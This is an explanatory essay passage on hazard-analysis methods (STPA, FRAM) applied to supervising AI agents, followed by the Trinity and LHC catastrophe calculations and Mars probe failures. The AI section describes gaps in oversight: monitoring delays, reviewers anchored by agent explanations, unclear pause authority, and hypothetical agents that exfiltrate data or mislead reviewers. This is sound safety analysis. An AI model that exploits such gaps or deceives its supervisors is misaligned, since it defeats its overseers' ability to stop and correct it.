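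Most of this evidence comes from people who developed or teach STPA. Even *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the US aviation regulator, has a lead author who co-wrote the STPA handbook. STPA's unbroken record of success in these comparisons is also a little suspicious, since enthusiasts may put more effort into it or know it better than the older methods. Leveson was careful about this in at least one case, when STPA found risks missing from a NASA analysis. She noted that there was no way to tell whether NASA's staff had overlooked them or had considered and discarded them.

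STPA is probably better at finding accidents that involve software, people and misunderstandings between them, because it makes the team examine these, but how much better is uncertain. For a pump or a pressure vessel, HAZOP may do just as well.

### A pause that comes too late

Suppose a company lets an AI agent tidy its customer database, and a human reviewer can send the agent two commands, "pause" and "resume". The loss is the permanent destruction of customer records. The hazard is that the agent keeps running while it is deleting records that have no backup. The reviewer gets feedback as alerts from monitoring software that reads the agent's activity log.

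The team applies the four questions to "pause":

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The reviewer leaves the agent running while it deletes the records |
| Given | The reviewer pauses the agent after it has removed the old records and before it has saved the new ones |
| Too late | The reviewer pauses the agent after the records have gone |
| Stopped too soon | The reviewer lets the agent resume before anyone has corrected its instructions |

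Take the late pause. The reviewer may believe that the agent is working on a test copy, or may need a manager's permission to stop it. The pause may stop the agent but not the deletions it has already queued. Or the feedback may simply be slow. Suppose the agent needs 6 minutes to delete everything, and these are the longest delays:

| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Log reaches the monitoring software | 5 |
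| Software scores the log and sends an alert | 1 |
| Alert waits for the reviewer | 4 |
| Reviewer reads it and decides | 3 |
| Agent stops | 1 |
| Total | 14 |

Hiring more reviewers or training them better would not solve the problem, even though the human is the most visible part of this loop. A reviewer who reacted instantly would save only 7 of the 14 minutes, and the pause would still come a minute late, so the fix has to be made elsewhere in the loop.

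The company could instead make the agent ask for approval before it deletes anything permanently. Or it could keep deleted records for 30 days, so that a mistaken deletion could be reversed within that time. Each remedy needs its own analysis. For example, "approve" is a new command, and a reviewer who receives 200 requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

All the numbers are invented, but the team could have done this work before the agent first accessed the database. The team would only need to know that a model could delete records, not why it might do so.

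### Gaps in the supervision of AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to the way AI companies supervise their own agents. Mylius started from a published plan for supervising a possibly untrustworthy agent that does research inside an AI company. He listed six possible losses and concentrated on one, the loss of the company's intellectual property. He then chose one of 18 listed hazards, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders, and followed the four steps from there.

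*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper on coding agents, is the most thorough attempt so far. It models a generic AI company from public documents and gives it a reasonable set of safeguards, including activity logs, automated monitoring, human code review and restrictions on what the agent can reach. It counts control as lost when people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

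They used STPA alongside two related methods. System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) treats written policies as an early design and looks for missing controllers and feedback. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into an accident even when nobody has made a definite mistake. They chose not to use HAZOP because it assumes that parts have a clear design intent and that there is no adversary, or FMEA because it examines components one at a time.

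Several of the gaps concern who has the authority to stop an agent. In one of Mylius's scenarios, staff detect that the agent is trying to send data out but delay shutting it down because the company wants the research finished and the security staff lack the power to insist. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap in the published policies, which describe a power to pause or restrict an agent without saying who holds it. The policies do name someone who can expand an agent's use before an audit, but nobody responsible for cutting it back.

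The companies may have someone in the role, as the researchers acknowledge, but outsiders cannot check. The same was true of two duties connected with legal obligations: assessing catastrophic risks and sending regular summaries of them.

Other gaps concern time. The STPA part of the study identified an unsafe control action very like the late pause: the safety team shuts down a copy of the agent after it has produced something harmful. In one scenario the team sees the problem but its approval procedure takes too long, and in another the warning sits in a queue. According to the public record, monitoring had a delay of 30 minutes, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had said their monitoring happens after a session ends, so a warning may arrive when the agent's code is already in use.

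Mylius also found missing feedback. In one scenario, the software sends a command to the agent's system and assumes that it worked, with nothing to confirm the result. The indicator light at Three Mile Island had the same flaw, because it showed that the valve had been told to close, not whether it had closed. This suggests that some old lessons transfer to AI, at least when someone asks a question general enough to bring them up.

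Both studies identify human reviewers as a weak point. The plan Mylius examined assumed that the agent could not persuade the reviewer, and he thought that assumption needed its own safeguard. Carlucci and colleagues describe a subtler problem. When a coding agent submits its work with an explanation, someone who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code fits it instead of judging the code independently. More time would not necessarily help, because even a careful reader can be anchored by the explanation.

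The FRAM analysis suggested that good safeguards could also decay together. Staff grant exceptions to the rules, switch off alerts that have never caught anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each step is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the margin for error, so safeguards that looked independent may let through the same problems. An event tree that multiplied their failure probabilities would then far underestimate the chance that they all fail.

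None of these findings shows that anything has gone wrong at a real company. Mylius analysed a plan that was not meant to be exhaustive, and he accepts that another systematic method might have found the same gaps. Carlucci and colleagues worked from published descriptions and did not rank their hazards because the necessary data are not public. They want companies to track measures such as the time from an alert to an intervention and the number and age of exceptions to the rules, and to publish summaries while giving an auditor the full figures. This would help to settle which gaps are real.

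The companies could also test the method themselves with little effort. Mylius suggests a trial by one or two people on a single threat. The company could then compare the results with what its existing process had found. He estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. When he wrote, the leading companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but no systematic search for hazards.

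Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, tried to make such searches easier. They examined each part of a simple control loop, from the controller to the process it controls and back through the sensors, and asked how the characteristics of AI could weaken it. The AI can be either the controller or what is being controlled. From this they produced a set of prompts for people who run systems containing AI, and tried them out on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

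The prompts cover an ordinary system with one controller, during normal operation. The paper does not yet fully deal with groups of AI agents, systems that modify themselves, or systems with no single controller. It calls it "an open question" whether the approach would work for an AI with general abilities at or above the human level. These gaps include many of the cases where an unrecoverable failure seems most likely.

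### How far to trust the diagram

An STPA team can examine only the commands in its diagram, and engineers at the rental-car company would probably not have included a ferry. The results also depend on which loss the team studies. Mylius looked at stolen data, while Carlucci and colleagues looked mainly at control over a company's code and infrastructure, so they found different things.

Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably draw a different structure and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to make judgements visible so that others can challenge them. This is a fair defence when a reader thinks a box in the structure is wrong, but it doesn't help much when nobody has thought of a box that should be there. They also used one language model to suggest loss scenarios and another to group them, and they warn that this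 may have skewed what they considered. As with HAZOP, the way to measure how much the results depend on the analysts is to give two teams the same documents and compare their findings.

It is harder to show that an analysis is complete. Pereira and colleagues count it as an advantage of STPA that the work ends once the team has analysed every control action. This helps with planning, since Mylius numbers at least 24 commands and asking four questions about each gives 96 boxes to fill. But a full table doesn't prove that the analysis is complete. The final step, finding causes, has no definite end, because there is always another possible reason for a late command. The handbook's claim that STPA can ensure that an analysis "includes all potential causal factors in losses" is therefore too strong. Mylius makes the more defensible claim that nobody can be highly confident of having missed nothing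 important without a systematic method, though this doesn't imply that using one justifies such confidence.

A learning system raises a further difficulty because it may change after the analysis. The missile-defence analysts updated their diagrams and worksheets when the system changed, which works if somebody notices that they need updating. When an AI company replaces a model with a more capable one, the diagram stays the same, because the new model occupies the same box with the same arrows going in and out. But the agent's behaviour may change suddenly while the monitoring remains tuned to the old model, which is another pattern Carlucci and colleagues describe.

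Some of the results should still hold after such a change. One safety constraint, which applies to any model, is that safeguards must always match what the model can do, and that if they fall behind, the company must strengthen them or restrict the model. The scenarios are more likely to become outdated, so it would make sense to record what each one assumes about the model and check those assumptions at every upgrade. The checks would need capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, because the diagram doesn't contain that information.

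An AI that worked against its supervisors would be a harder test. FRAM does not cover this case, since it assumes that everyone is trying to do their job, but STPA can at least represent it. Leveson treats sabotage and accident alike, using the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian centrifuges. As she describes it, the worm made the controller's process model show the machines spinning more slowly than they were, so the controller kept speeding them up. An STPA would likewise include an AI that misled its reviewers as a cause of false feedback. The team could then ask for a second source of feedback that the AI cannot influence. But they cannot use STPA to find out whether such a source exists for a very capable model, because that depends on the model.

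Leveson argued that engineers should keep AI out of nuclear command and control because they cannot make it trustworthy enough for the foreseeable future, even with new methods of analysis. She also wanted them to replace software with simpler hardware wherever the hardware was easier to verify. An AI company cannot keep AI out of its own product, but it can follow her second recommendation when it builds the mechanism that pauses an agent, because that mechanism does not need to contain an AI model.

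## Calculating a catastrophe in advance: the first atomic test and the Large Hadron Collider

A HAZOP or an STPA produces a list of ways a system could fail, and nobody can show that the list is complete. Physicists can sometimes avoid this problem by calculating a limit that holds however the failure begins. They tried this for two experiments that people feared could end all life on Earth: the first atomic test, in 1945, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator that CERN started up near Geneva in 2008.

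### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

Before the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might start nuclear fusion in the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen. If two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can fuse and release energy, which heats the surrounding air and could make more nuclei fuse. If the reaction sustained itself, it would spread around the planet.

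Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. They compared how fast fusion would add energy to hot air with how fast the air would lose it. The safety factor is the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain. If it stays above 1 at every temperature, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out regardless of what started it.

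The gain depends on how many nitrogen nuclei there are, how fast they move, how likely a collision is to cause fusion and how much energy each fusion releases. Nobody had measured how likely fusion was, so the three physicists assumed that almost every collision that was hard enough would cause it. They also assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most they expected from any common reaction. Their stated policy was to exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure.

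Air loses energy mainly through electrons, which give off radiation when they swerve past nuclei. This radiation escapes because air is so transparent to it. At lower temperatures, the losses were thousands of times larger than the gains from fusion. This ratio, the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. Even at that temperature, the air would lose more energy than fusion supplied.

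A factor of 1.6 is a small margin when the risk is the end of the world, but no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The fast particles from fusion travel about 57 metres before losing their energy, so they would escape from a smaller fireball. Heating a sphere of that radius would take the energy of well over 1,000 tonnes of fissile material, and at most 1% of a bomb's energy would heat the air in the way required. Trinity fell short of the required heating by a factor of about 100 million. In such a large fireball, the electrons would also lose energy by scattering light, which adds to the margin.

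The report ends less confidently than it begins. It does not rule out some more complicated kind of burning, and it notes that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and has little experimental support.

Later work supported them. Measurements suggest that nitrogen nuclei fuse at most half as readily as they had assumed, which would roughly double the minimum safety factor. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require both a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has.

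It is less clear what the physicists knew on the day of the test, because LA-602 was written a year later. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they already knew that ignition was impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it. Teller was a little more guarded. In October 1945 he told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had been extrapolating further from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to stress the contrast. LA-602 contains a ratio of energies and no probability, although in a popular story the project's leaders accepted a three-in-a-million chance of ignition.

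### Castle Bravo, 1954

Weapons physicists could also be badly wrong. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its Los Alamos designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Castle* blames the exposure partly on the high yield, but also on poor weather forecasting, the failure to postpone the test when the weather changed, and the failure to evacuate nearby islands beforehand.

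For decades the standard explanation was that the designers had left out a reaction. Most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which they supposedly treated as inert, although fast neutrons can split it and produce tritium, a powerful fusion fuel. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) used this case as its main example of a scientific model that failed because it was too narrow.

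The lithium-7 explanation is wrong, according to *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024). Modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where both work, show that lithium-7 added little to Bravo's yield. At their request, colleagues at Livermore checked this with their own codes and got similar results. The explanation was easy to believe because lithium-7 really was poorly understood. Between March and July 1954, the estimated likelihood of the tritium reaction rose more than sixfold. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the error lay elsewhere, perhaps in how the designers modelled materials under extreme conditions, but the cause may never be known. Many people learned the wrong lesson from this failure, even though there were survivors, records and 70 years in which to study it.

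Even so, the physicists became better at judging their own uncertainty. Nuclear Weapon Archive lists the ranges they predicted before and after Bravo, in megatons:

| Test | Range in January 1954 | Range after Bravo | Measured yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 4–8 | | 15 |
| Romeo | 1.5–7 | 1.5–15 | 11 |
| Koon | 0.33–2.5 | 0.33–4 | 0.11 |
| Union | 1–6 | 1–18 | 6.9 |
| Yankee | Different device planned | 7.5–15 | 13.5 |
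| Nectar | 1–2.5 | 1–5 | 1.69 |

Only one of the five January ranges contained the measured yield, compared with four of the five later ones. The later ranges did better largely because the physicists widened them to reflect their uncertainty. Union's new range, for example, ran from 1 to 18 megatons.

Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the prediction, a larger error than LA-602's safety factor of 1.6 would have covered. But Bravo's designers made a best estimate, which could be wrong in either direction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated a limit, so where they had to guess, they assumed the more dangerous value. They also had a second safety factor, of about 100 million, in the energy a bomb could supply.

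### Black holes, strangelets and cosmic rays

The LHC collides two beams of protons head-on at almost the speed of light. Each collision has about the energy of two colliding mosquitoes, but concentrates it in a space far smaller than an atom. Critics feared that these collisions might produce something that would grow and consume the Earth.

One possible danger was a microscopic black hole. The LHC cannot make one under Einstein's theory of gravity, but it might if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at very short distances. Another was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary matter. If strangelets were stable and had a negative charge, they might convert ordinary nuclei into more strange matter. Physicists also considered whether a collision could shift empty space into a lower-energy state, which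 would spread at the speed of light.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), commissioned by CERN, relies largely on a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth since it formed, some with far more energy than the LHC can produce. About 250,000 a second arrive with enough energy to match an LHC collision, which adds up to more than 3 × 10^22 collisions over 4.5 billion years. About 2 × 10^17 collisions were due to take place in the LHC's two largest detectors combined, so the Earth has already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has survived the equivalent of about a billion.

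The comparison with cosmic rays is weaker for particles that the LHC might produce at low speed. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving fast. In the LHC, the two beams' motions largely cancel, so a new particle could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. If a cosmic ray made a stable black hole with no electric charge, it might fly straight through the Earth without doing anything, so the planet's survival would be little evidence that a slow one is safe.

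Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered this in several steps:

1. A microscopic black hole should vanish almost at once, by a process named Hawking radiation. Physicists widely accept the theory but had never observed the process directly.
2. If it did not vanish, it would often carry an electric charge, because the quarks that made it do. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped charged black holes from cosmic rays, and both are still here.
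3. If it were both stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars would settle the matter. These stars are so dense that they would stop even a fast neutral black hole, which would then consume them from inside. Astronomers see such stars that are a billion or more years old.

The third step depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions would strengthen gravity. If that distance is under about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun died. If it is over about 1.5 nanometres, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed the dense stars. The ranges overlap, so they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, much as LA-602 had exaggerated the danger.

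To assess the danger from strangelets, Ellis and colleagues relied partly on results from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which had been running in the United States since 2000. Its collisions reach more than a trillion degrees, and a strangelet would be about as likely to form in them as an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot and contain fewer of the particles a strangelet needs, so the danger should be lower than at RHIC.

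These are strong arguments, but CERN was not a neutral judge. Four of the five reviewers, including Mangano, worked there. The reviewers wrote that black holes posed "no conceivable danger", which went further than Giddings and Mangano's claim of no significant risk. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's 2003 safety report had relied on black holes evaporating, whereas the 2008 review relied on cosmic rays. The conclusion stayed the same while the main argument for it changed, which is a reason to ask how likely such arguments are to contain mistakes.

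### When the calculation may be wrong

An earlier calculation for RHIC put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in it. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

Their point is that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. Then:

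P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000, and the risk of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The first term is just under 1 in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. The total is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

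Making the calculated probability even smaller therefore barely changes the total. Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Replacing 1 in a billion with 10^−40 in the example lowers the total by about 0.1%.

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years without knowing about radioactive heat. The model may leave out something the theory covers, or the arithmetic may contain a mistake. They based the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw partly on a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That is a rough guide at best for physics, and many flawed papers are never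 retracted.

The risk if the argument is flawed, P(X|not A), is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that its safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, expected deaths would stay within that limit only if the risk given a flaw was below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low, and wanted more analysis before CERN relied on the report.

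That seems too pessimistic. A mistake in a safety argument does not make the feared event likely, and a black-hole disaster would still need extra dimensions, stable black holes and rapid growth. But this judgement has to come from someone's knowledge of the physics rather than from the formula, and it may also be wrong.

Adding a second independent argument helps more than making the first one more precise. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the risk of disaster would then be 1 in 1,000, this possibility adds only 1 in a billion to the total risk. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for combining arguments in this way.

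The arguments have to be independent, though. Giddings and Mangano say that the process that would strip a black hole of its charge relies on quantum principles like those behind Hawking radiation. This makes it hard to imagine a black hole that is both stable and neutral, but one error in those principles could undermine the first two steps together. The dense-star argument is more valuable because it relies mainly on astronomy and well-tested physics at larger scales.

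### What survivors can infer from surviving

RHIC had been running for five years when *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) pointed out a gap in its safety case. The Earth's long survival does not by itself show that planet-destroying events are rare. Even if such events struck a typical planet every 10,000 years, anyone able to ask how rare they are would be on a planet that had escaped.

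They looked for evidence that did not depend on the Earth having survived. The other planets in the solar system are intact, and so are many very old stars. This evidence doesn't help with a change in empty space that spreads at the speed of light, because nobody could see it before it arrived. For that case, they used the time when the Earth formed. If such changes were common, few regions of space would last long, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The chance of a region surviving for time t is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes. If τ were a billion years, a planet that formed 3 billion years later than another would be about 20 times less likely to have survived to the same age.

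The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded from this, with 99.9% confidence, that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. Natural collisions should trigger such catastrophes at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion a year.

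*Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, a reply, argues that this inference is fundamentally wrong because it treats each planet as at risk from the Big Bang onwards, including billions of years before the planet existed. That makes sense for a change in space itself, which could destroy the region where a planet would later form, but it makes little sense for most of the other disasters Tegmark and Bostrom discuss. Hostile robots, for example, would be more likely to colonise existing planets than to wait for new ones to form. The objection does not affect the evidence from other planets and old stars.

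In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extended the worry to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. They argued that estimating these risks from past frequencies systematically underestimates the disasters that leave no observers. Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of a huge impact, and life survives one impact in ten. On average, 500 planets escape, and life survives on 50 of the 500 that are hit. Observers will then find a crater on only 50 of the 550 living planets, or about 9%, although the true risk was 50%.

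Critics, including the philosopher Teru Thomas, deny that this biases a careful estimate. In a group of 1,000 safer planets, where the chance of an impact is 5%, 950 escape and five are hit but keep their life. An observer who takes survival for granted learns little from finding no crater, because 91% of observers in the dangerous group and 99.5% in the safe group see none. But planets in the dangerous group are also less likely to have observers. If an observer counts that as evidence, the relevant figures are the 500 of the 1,000 dangerous planets that have observers who see no crater, and the 950 of the safe ones. That favours safety by almost two to one, exactly as if there were no selection effect.

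The dispute is therefore about whether people should treat their own existence as evidence. EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* traces the bias to estimates that implicitly assume observers exist, and the critics reject that assumption. If the critics are right, the rule of three applies to extinction as it does to other events, but a dozen years without a catastrophe at the LHC would still leave a yearly risk of up to 25% plausible.

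Physicists could judge the LHC without settling this. If black holes destroyed distant white dwarfs, people on Earth would survive to notice that such stars were missing. The best evidence about a failure that cannot be undone comes from places where the same process could cause the damage without killing the observer.

### Is there a comparable argument for AI?

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew that the answer depended on energy, and they had well-tested physics for how hot air gains and loses it. Where they lacked a measurement, they could assume a value that clearly overstated the danger. AI developers have no comparable theory of trained models. They can predict fairly well how a model's average error falls as they train it with more computing power, but not whether the model will deceive its supervisors in a new situation. They also don't know what worst-case value to assume for a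 model's tendency to deceive.

AI also has no equivalent of cosmic rays, whose collisions were reassuring because many were more energetic than anything the LHC could produce. Experience with AI comes mostly from models weaker than the next one. For strangelets, physicists could argue from the safety of weaker machines to the safety of stronger ones, but only because they had reasons to think the danger fell as the energy rose. With AI, the ability to do harm is likely to rise with capability.

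Developers can still calculate some limits without understanding the model. A program cannot use more computing power than its machines provide, or send data faster than its network connection allows. These limits resemble the one on the energy a bomb could supply. They would be useful for a system with little access to the outside world, but become much weaker when a company gives its agents email accounts, money and thousands of computers.

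*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI differs only in degree from other risks in lacking objective probabilities, since risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and disputed expert judgements. That is a good reason to act on such judgements when waiting is itself a choice. The essay also rejects the objection that worrying about tiny probabilities would forbid almost everything, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

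This changes what Ord and colleagues' formula can contribute. If an expert's argument puts the risk at 10%, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed can barely change the total risk. But a chance that low would be hard to defend for any current argument about advanced AI. If the chance were one in two, the total would depend heavily on the risk if the argument is flawed, for which even the physicists had no calculation.

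## Space probes and the argument over the first critical try in AI

AI developers have no calculation that puts an upper limit on the danger, so they have to rely mostly on tests and experience with weaker systems. Spacecraft engineers do much the same for each new probe, because they can rarely repair one after launch. In a 2026 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used two lost Mars probes to argue that humanity will face a similar problem with AI and that failing at it would kill everyone. Records of the losses support part of his argument, but they also describe mistakes that ordinary checks could have caught.

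### Viking 1, 1982

Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976 for a mission planned to last about 90 days. Six years later it was still sending pictures and weather readings, and NASA hoped to keep it going until 1994. Engineers could no longer touch the lander, but they could change its software by radio.

By early 1982, three of the Viking lander's four batteries were losing capacity. Experts recommended a new charging routine, and controllers transmitted it on 19 November. The lander never replied. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, describes the attempts to recover it. Controllers first suspected that a low-voltage switch had tripped. Within a week they realised that the battery instructions had overwritten the data that kept the antenna pointing at Earth. According to AMSAT, an amateur radio satellite organisation, the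 controllers' chart of the lander's memory did not reflect earlier software changes. If so, they had no easy way to see that the overwritten space was in use.

The lander's backups did not help. One of its two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through the steerable antenna. In January 1982 engineers had prepared for the loss of the second receiver by programming the lander to start transmitting on its own if it received nothing for about two months, but that signal would have gone out through the same antenna. Ground stations listened for it in February 1983 and detected nothing.

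Staff also made errors during the rescue attempt. They loaded Viking's commands by hand because NASA had retired the computers that once sent them automatically, and in early December they left a required string of bits out of three transmissions. The mission ended in March, but JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) says the laboratory would listen once more in May.

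Yudkowsky argues that the update channel made the lander easier to fix, but once the channel itself failed, engineers had no way to reach a broken machine on another planet. He is right, and the same applies to any mechanism for retraining or shutting down an AI. But engineers made Viking's fatal error on Earth, in a routine change to a machine that had already far outlived its mission. A rehearsal on an accurate copy of the lander's memory would probably have exposed the error.

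### Mars Observer, 1993

Mars Observer, which cost about $800 million, left Earth in September 1992. Its fuel and oxidiser, which ignite on contact, were in separate tanks. Before the main engines could slow it into orbit around Mars, valves had to open and let helium pressurise both tanks. The spacecraft began this step on 21 August 1993 with its transmitter off, because engineers feared the shock of the valves firing might damage the transmitter. Its signal should have returned after 14 minutes, but never did.

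The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) had no wreckage and no data from the crucial minutes. It considered about 60 possible causes and eliminated most. It judged the most probable to be that a gram or two of oxidiser had leaked backwards through the check valves during the eleven-month flight and condensed in cold tubing. Helium rushing in would then have swept the oxidiser into the fuel line, where the two would have burned and burst the tube. The escaping gas could then have set the spacecraft spinning too fast to communicate. The board estimated that 20 milligrams of oxidiser could release enough heat to make a centimetre of the titanium tubing lose nearly all its strength.

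The board could not prove this. When researchers mixed the two liquids in similar tubing, most trials produced no surge in pressure, though one bulged the steel pipe. Three other explanations also remained possible, including a short circuit.

For Yudkowsky, the case shows that a machine can pass its tests on Earth and still fail in conditions that the tests did not reproduce. NASA had experience with earlier probes and an excellent grasp of the physics, and it still lost the spacecraft. But the board's findings are more encouraging about testing than his essay implies. The check valves were designed for satellites in Earth orbit, where they did not need to stay leak-proof for months in the cold. The programme accepted them because of their record on those satellites, which the board called a "heritage trap". After the loss, engineers tested identical valves on the ground for up to about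 300 hours and found a surprising amount of leakage. A fairly modest test before launch could have revealed the danger.

A lesson from earlier missions may have helped cause the loss. The original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch, which would have left little time for a leak. According to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994), managers decided in February 1992 to wait until the spacecraft was near Mars, because early pressurisation had caused problems on other missions. On Viking, for example, leaking propellants had formed salts that could make a pressure regulator leak. Avoiding this known hazard left eleven months for an unknown one to develop. The toy model of transfer leaves out the possibility that applying a lesson can help cause a failure.

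NASA could at least try again. Mars Global Surveyor, launched in 1996, carried versions of most of the lost instruments and studied the planet for years.

### The James Webb Space Telescope, 2021

When the Hubble telescope turned out to have a misshapen mirror, astronauts corrected for it in orbit. They could not have done this for the James Webb Space Telescope, which works about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. Webb was too big to fit in its rocket unfolded, so it had to travel folded and then open in space, along with a sunshield the size of a tennis court.

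According to Many Worlds' *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (2021), the telescope required about 50 deployments and had 344 single-point failures, steps that had to work for the mission to succeed. That was about three times as many as a landing on Mars. If each step had worked independently 99% of the time, the chance of all 344 working would have been about 3%. At 99.9% each, it would have been 71%. For a 99% chance of overall success, each step could fail no more than about once in 34,000 attempts. By the rule of three, demonstrating that through trials alone would take about 100,000 attempts per step without a failure. NASA could not run nearly that many trials, so it had to combine tests with physics and generous design margins.

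Engineers shook the telescope and exposed it to intense sound to imitate a launch. In 2017 they kept the mirrors and instruments in a vacuum chamber in Houston for about 100 days, at temperatures close to those in space. They also practised unfolding the sunshield in a clean room, using equipment that offset its weight. No chamber could hold the complete observatory with the sunshield open, so they tested large parts separately and used computer models to predict how the whole would behave.

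The tests found mistakes as well as design problems. In 2018 screws and washers came loose from the sunshield's covers after a simulated launch. NASA had asked a board led by the retired aerospace executive Thomas Young to review the project. Aerospace America reported that the board found two problems had been discovered later than they should have been, which suggested that others might remain. In *Statement By Thomas Young At Hearing on James Webb Space Telescope*, Young (2018) told Congress that NASA needed to carry out all 32 of the board's recommendations to give the mission its best chance.

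NASA (2018) moved the launch to March 2021 and put the telescope's lifetime cost at $9.66 billion, a figure that covers much more than testing. The launch later slipped to December. Even with that budget, NASA had reason to limit testing, because handling a delicate machine can damage it. Leitner and Hyde (2022) describe how NASA weighed this risk about a year before launch and decided against further tests.

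The Webb telescope launched on 25 December 2021. Parrish and Starr write in a NASA paper that a problem with any one deployment could have ended the mission. Everything opened over the next two weeks. Controllers supervised the main steps and could stop between them. When switches did not show that the sunshield's cover had rolled back, the team checked temperature and gyroscope readings before continuing. Mars Observer, by contrast, carried out the dangerous step from a stored list of commands while its transmitter was off. The investigation board thought a slower sequence, with data coming back at each stage, might have let controllers catch the fault in time.

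NASA credits Webb's success to extensive testing. That is probably right, although one success is not enough to tell whether the mission had a 99% or a 70% chance of working. Webb shows that people can get a very complicated machine to work on its first real attempt, at least when they understand the physics, can rehearse most of the steps and are willing to delay for years.

### Yudkowsky: experiments teach something, but not enough

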